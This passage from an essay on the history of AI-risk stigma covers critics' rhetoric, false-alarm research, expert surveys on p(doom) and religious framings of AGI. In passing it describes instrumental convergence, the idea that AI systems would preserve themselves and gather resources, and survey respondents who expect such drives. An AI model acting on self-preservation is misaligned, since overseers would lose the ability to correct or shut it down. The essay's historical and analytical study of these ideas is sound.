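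Critics could also use the forecasters' vocabulary without naming the forecasters. In *Countering singularity sensationalism*, a review of three books about robots for *Nature*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2015) cited the warning that Hawking and Russell had published the year before with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The review's title linked that warning to a word Vinge and Kurzweil had made famous, even though Russell was a leading AI researcher and Goldberg's own colleague.

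Other critics blamed fiction and named none of the early academics. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* (2014) traced Hawking's fear to *The Terminator* and to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". It claimed that the release of a Johnny Depp film had prompted his article, and took this as proof that science fiction "can trick even geniuses into embarrassing themselves". It wrongly called Hawking a Nobel winner and left out his co-author Russell, an AI researcher who would have been harder to portray as fooled by films. LeCun and Ng, the best-known sceptics of those years, talked about hype and how far off the danger was.

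Later replies by Bishop and Spiegel, and Bundy's 2017 article, mention Warwick, but as an earlier example of the idea or a source of it. The AAAI panel had named Kurzweil. De Garis hardly appears except in the work of an advocate, Yampolskiy, who cited him in a 2021 survey of scepticism, both for predicting a war over AI and as proof that some AI researchers would make room for superintelligent successors.

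### Places where few people knew the early figures

Nobody seems to have compared the reception of AI risk across countries, but the cases in this history do not fit the usual account well. Warwick was far better known in Britain than in North America. Yet McAllester complained of dismissive colleagues in the United States, and Krueger met the worst of the mockery in Montreal, where Bengio attributed the worry to science fiction.

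Britain, where Warwick was most visible, was an early home for the subject. Legg co-founded DeepMind in London, and when Yampolskiy listed universities with centres for AI safety, he named MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. This is limited evidence about the stigma in computer science, because philosophers had a large part in founding the British centres.

Kurzweil is harder to test in this way because his books sold around the world, so the usual account is more plausible for him than for Warwick or de Garis. But the subject gained respectability while Kurzweil kept repeating his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, and while Warwick was still warning interviewers in 2019. If their claims had been the main cause of the stigma, the subject should have recovered only after people forgot them.

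### Whether one false alarm spoils the next

The usual account also assumes that people who have heard a false alarm trust later alarms less. Psychologists who study alarm systems call this the "cry wolf phenomenon". *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how it arises when designers set the alarm threshold very low so that the system misses nothing. Most of the alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or less often.

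The effect can be large in animals. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played eight alarm calls to magpies in Western Australia. When there was no snake, the birds spent 59 per cent of their time on the lookout after the first call and only 9 per cent after the eighth. When the researchers supplied evidence of a snake, that share fell only from 72 per cent to 56 per cent.

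Results for people are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies had found that drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms. Others had found that the rate made little difference, and one had found a benefit, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were harmed less when it missed a hazard.

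In all these tests, the same listener hears the same alarm repeatedly and soon learns whether it was right. By contrast, nobody in 2000 could check an AI prediction about 2030, and later warnings usually came from someone else. No experiment seems to have tested how people respond to a careful warning after another person's prediction of doom has failed.

An experiment on internet searches is somewhat more relevant. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports that when people saw pages mixing true and false information, the false results did not lower their trust in the accurate ones. A banner that drew attention to the reputation of the sources did lower it. People who saw the banner gave accurate results an average trust rating of 2.47, against 2.72 for people who saw none. The difference is small, and reading search results is very different from following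 a dispute between professors. But if the pattern carried over, Warwick's claims alone would have done little damage to better arguments. A general announcement that people who talk about robot takeover are unreliable, which the SSAISB's committee came close to making, might have done more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also provides some evidence on extreme messengers. It reports a survey at Harvard University, where an audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title is as blunt as anything Warwick wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject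 beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

These people had chosen to attend, and most were already worried. The survey had no comparison group that heard a milder talk, and it recorded opinions soon after the event. There were probably few experts in the room, so 20 per cent of them may be a handful of people. Still, the split is what the usual account would predict. A stark message won over newcomers and lost support, if anywhere, among people who knew the field, whose respect the careful advocates needed. The survey had no question about whether the experts who moved down would then have listened less to someone like Russell.

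### The rival explanations

The field's broken promises and the AI winters had made researchers wary of forecasting human-level machines well before Warwick's book appeared. They distrusted hopeful predictions as much as frightening ones, which explains why people put Legg on the "lunatic fringe" merely for expecting AGI. This wariness explains less well why students in Montreal thought Krueger mad in 2013, since they had not lived through the collapse of the expert-systems firms and were working on a method that was having great success.

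Science fiction can explain more of the ridicule. Films reached people who had never heard of Warwick, and shaped what they pictured when someone said that a machine might destroy humanity. Yampolskiy thinks that sensational coverage has given many AI researchers "Terminator-aversion", so that they equate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood. But this explanation overlaps with the one it is supposed to replace, because newspapers wanted Warwick for sounding like a film, and his professorship allowed them to present a story like a film plot as news. His book's American publisher advertised it with newspaper praise that included the *Daily Telegraph*'s "Grippingly horrible" and the *Daily Mail*'s "An apocalyptic view of what the future holds for mankind".

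Still, the press also ran stories about AI that had nothing to do with Warwick. In January 2001, The Register counted nine essays on AI in one day's list of stories on the BBC's website, including one on whether a human can love a robot. By its count, Warwick appeared in two and had inspired three more, which leaves four that he neither appeared in nor inspired. If he had never given an interview, the press would probably have found the subject anyway and treated it in much the same way.

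Honest technical doubt is the strongest explanation, because it accounts for both why specialists dismissed the danger and why they later stopped doing so. Before about 2015, most experts did not see how their programs could lead to a machine that could take over anything. The roboticist and novelist Daniel H. Wilson told Popular Science in 2014 that a walking, talking AI able to handle natural language was "very fanciful". Michael Littman, a computer scientist, compared work on AGI safety to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of the car. Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean quoted Littman's remark in a 2023 survey of scepticism and answered that AI already acts in the world, so work on safety can go on alongside work on the technology. That answer is good for 2023 but would have been weaker in 2005, when the systems that safety researchers would later study did not exist.

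Experts still disagree enormously about the danger, even when they know the same arguments. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates that run from 0 per cent for LeCun, through about 50 per cent for Hinton and Christiano, to almost 100 per cent for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. LeCun and Hinton shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so neither lacks expertise, and their disagreement is unlikely to come from anything a professor in Reading said in 1997. As of March 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an average 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

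For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI and received 111 replies. The answers, which give some idea of why experts disagree, fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks and 42 per cent thought that AGI is too far away to worry about.

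The experts who worried least also knew least about the arguments. Of all the experts, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, and it is central to the case for worrying. Field concluded that advocates should start by explaining the concepts. But the lack of worry could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who think a danger is imaginary seldom read about it. Yudkowsky coined one of the terms in the test, "coherent extrapolated volition", so the test partly measured who had read him. The percentages are rough because the response rate was 10 per cent and the safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge.

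To find out what sceptics object to, Field extracted the main objections from 42 interviews with AI experts and turned the nine most important into survey statements. They cover how far off advanced AI is, off-switches, whether AI will have goals, and whether safety work wastes time. None of them concerns earlier warnings that proved false, and neither does any of the more than thirty objections that Yampolskiy listed and classified in 2021. The closest were "AI risk is science fiction" and the argument that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying anyone, both of which he left for future work. This is evidence against the usual account, though people tend to give respectable reasons when asked, and few would admit that a subject embarrasses them.

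Some researchers also had an interest in protecting their field's reputation and funding. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it because they were worried about its effect on funding for AI research. In his survey, he lists this worry under "Keep it Quiet", meaning that public talk of danger might bring regulation or another AI winter. His account is one of the few pieces of direct testimony that professional interest led people to discourage discussion.

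He went too far in comparing the field to tobacco companies, which assured the public that cigarettes were safe when they had reason to know otherwise. AI researchers in 2005 had no such knowledge to hide. A motive is also easy to find for safety researchers, who have careers and grants of their own. And an interest in reputation cannot be fully separated from the early warnings. The SSAISB's committee was protecting its subject's reputation when it gave Warwick as a reason for its policy of not predicting, though Colton added that the committee had no wish to silence Warwick. This is the only document in which AI researchers say that one of the early figures changed how they behaved. The policy of saying nothing about the long term also left careful advocates with fewer colleagues to talk to.

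Many of the advocates also lacked relevant qualifications. Yudkowsky had no degree, Bostrom was a philosopher, Hawking and Tegmark were physicists, and Kurzweil held no academic post. A specialist with limited time has to ignore most outsiders who say that the specialist's work may end the world, and this is usually sensible. Yampolskiy argues that it does not matter that many safety researchers do not write code, because people can understand the danger of pandemics without working in a laboratory. But he applies the same rule to his opponents, complaining that people listen to professional atheists, web developers and psychologists on AI safety, and that most AI experts are not experts in safety either.

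A lack of credentials doesn't fully explain the stigma, because deep-learning researchers dismissed Russell even though he had written the standard textbook. Credentials do affect how much the early figures can be blamed for it. Warwick and de Garis held university posts in related subjects, so a colleague who wanted an example of an insider making wild claims could cite either. Yet Selman remembered the warnings as coming "from outside AI", which suggests that the AAAI panel either did not have those two in mind or did not count them as colleagues.

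### Geraci's case that the visions helped

Robert Geraci, the scholar of religion who read de Garis's war as an apocalypse, thought that such visions, which he called "Apocalyptic AI", had been remarkably successful. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, God will soon defeat evil and the faithful will live in a new kingdom in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly wrote that computing will soon defeat death and people will live for ever by copying their minds into machines. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, listed Warwick and de Garis among the supporting authors, but noted that Warwick expected people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies.

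As evidence, Geraci cited the attention respectable institutions had given these ideas. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, with more than 385,000 readers, published a special report on the singularity. Most contributors thought human-level machines were centuries away, if they came at all, but Geraci pointed out that the editors had found the question worth debating. Google helped fund Singularity University, which opened on a NASA campus in California and used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

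Congress invited Kurzweil to testify on a bill to fund nanotechnology research, and the resulting 2003 law included concerns about human cyborgs and "hyperintelligent machines". This is the best single piece of evidence that the singularity forecasters gave AI risk some standing, because legislators took it up six years before the AAAI panel reported. In Britain, a document written for the government also considered the possibility of intelligent machines. Some scientists dismissed it as uninformed, but it prompted them to hold a public discussion in April 2007.

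Geraci (2010) went on to argue in *Apocalyptic AI* that these visions influenced the policies of funding bodies. The publisher's summary names the US National Science Foundation and credits the visions with "helping to prioritize robotics and AI research". If so, AI researchers who complained about the futurists also owed part of their funding to the excitement that futurists created.

His evidence is thinner on this point. The 2003 law was about nanotechnology, and he wrote that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on it. Nanotechnology also had many conventional supporters, and Geraci did not show that Kurzweil's testimony was decisive. He also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, largely through a hobbyists' website, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the apocalyptic books, with Moravec and Kurzweil by far the most popular authors. These results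 may not hold for professors. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many had read *Mind Children*.

That last finding, that people had read the books but did not talk about them, may be his most useful evidence about the stigma. Jaron Lanier similarly complained that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. The finding also fits the experience of Legg and Davison, who took the prospect of human-level AI seriously after reading Kurzweil and expected colleagues to think them odd for it.

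Geraci's argument gives little reason to credit Warwick and de Garis, because the institutions he listed were responding to promises of immortality and economic growth, and seldom to warnings. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) gave them an even smaller place. It mainly credited Moravec and Kurzweil, and put Warwick, Vinge and de Garis in an endnote on "side contributions". The optimists did the most to make the subject famous, and may also have done the most to make it look like a religion.

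### Recent versions of the charge

The comparison with religion continued after the stigma in computer science ended. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2025, Heaven (2025) argued that belief in AGI involves magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a longing for transcendence. He thought this belief diverted money and talent from more tangible problems and served the interests of powerful companies.

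Heaven's term "conspiracy theory" fits poorly because the companies announce their plan in public. It fits better if he means a belief that persists after every missed date, since forecasters such as Moravec did keep moving their dates. But a forecast of AGI can also come true, and AI models now do a great deal of the intellectual work that contributors to *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 thought was centuries away.

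Others criticize the companies more than the believers. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* ties the idea to "fringe ideologies" and to the economic interests of those trying to build AGI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, writes in *The AGI Mythology* that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. This is partly true, since Legg both feared AGI and co-founded a company to build it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who finds it suspicious that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are those building it. Some of them are, but Russell, Bengio and Krueger are not.

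These critics do connect careful advocates with earlier futurists, as the usual account would suggest. Lawfare's review of *More Everything Forever*, by the science writer Adam Becker, groups Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil as "gurus" with a loosely shared vision, in which humanity either turns the stars into resources or becomes a resource itself. According to Yeager's *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*, Becker complains that such visions distract people from global warming, inequality and nuclear war. Globaia's family tree, based on work by the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, places Goertzel's hopes of "future magic" in the same lineage as the LessWrong forum. The recurring names are those of singularity enthusiasts and their heirs. Warwick's warnings of labour camps would do little to help a critic show that concern about AI risk grew out of a dream of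 immortality.

*The AI Apocalypse*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme, makes the plainest argument from past false alarms. It holds that the apocalypse people now predict is no different from those predicted in earlier ages, and that the warnings therefore matter less to policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Its false alarms are ancient prophecies, which failed long before anyone built a computer. Warnings about nuclear war also used the imagery of Revelation, and policymakers were right to take them seriously, so they would need some other reason to set aside warnings about AI.
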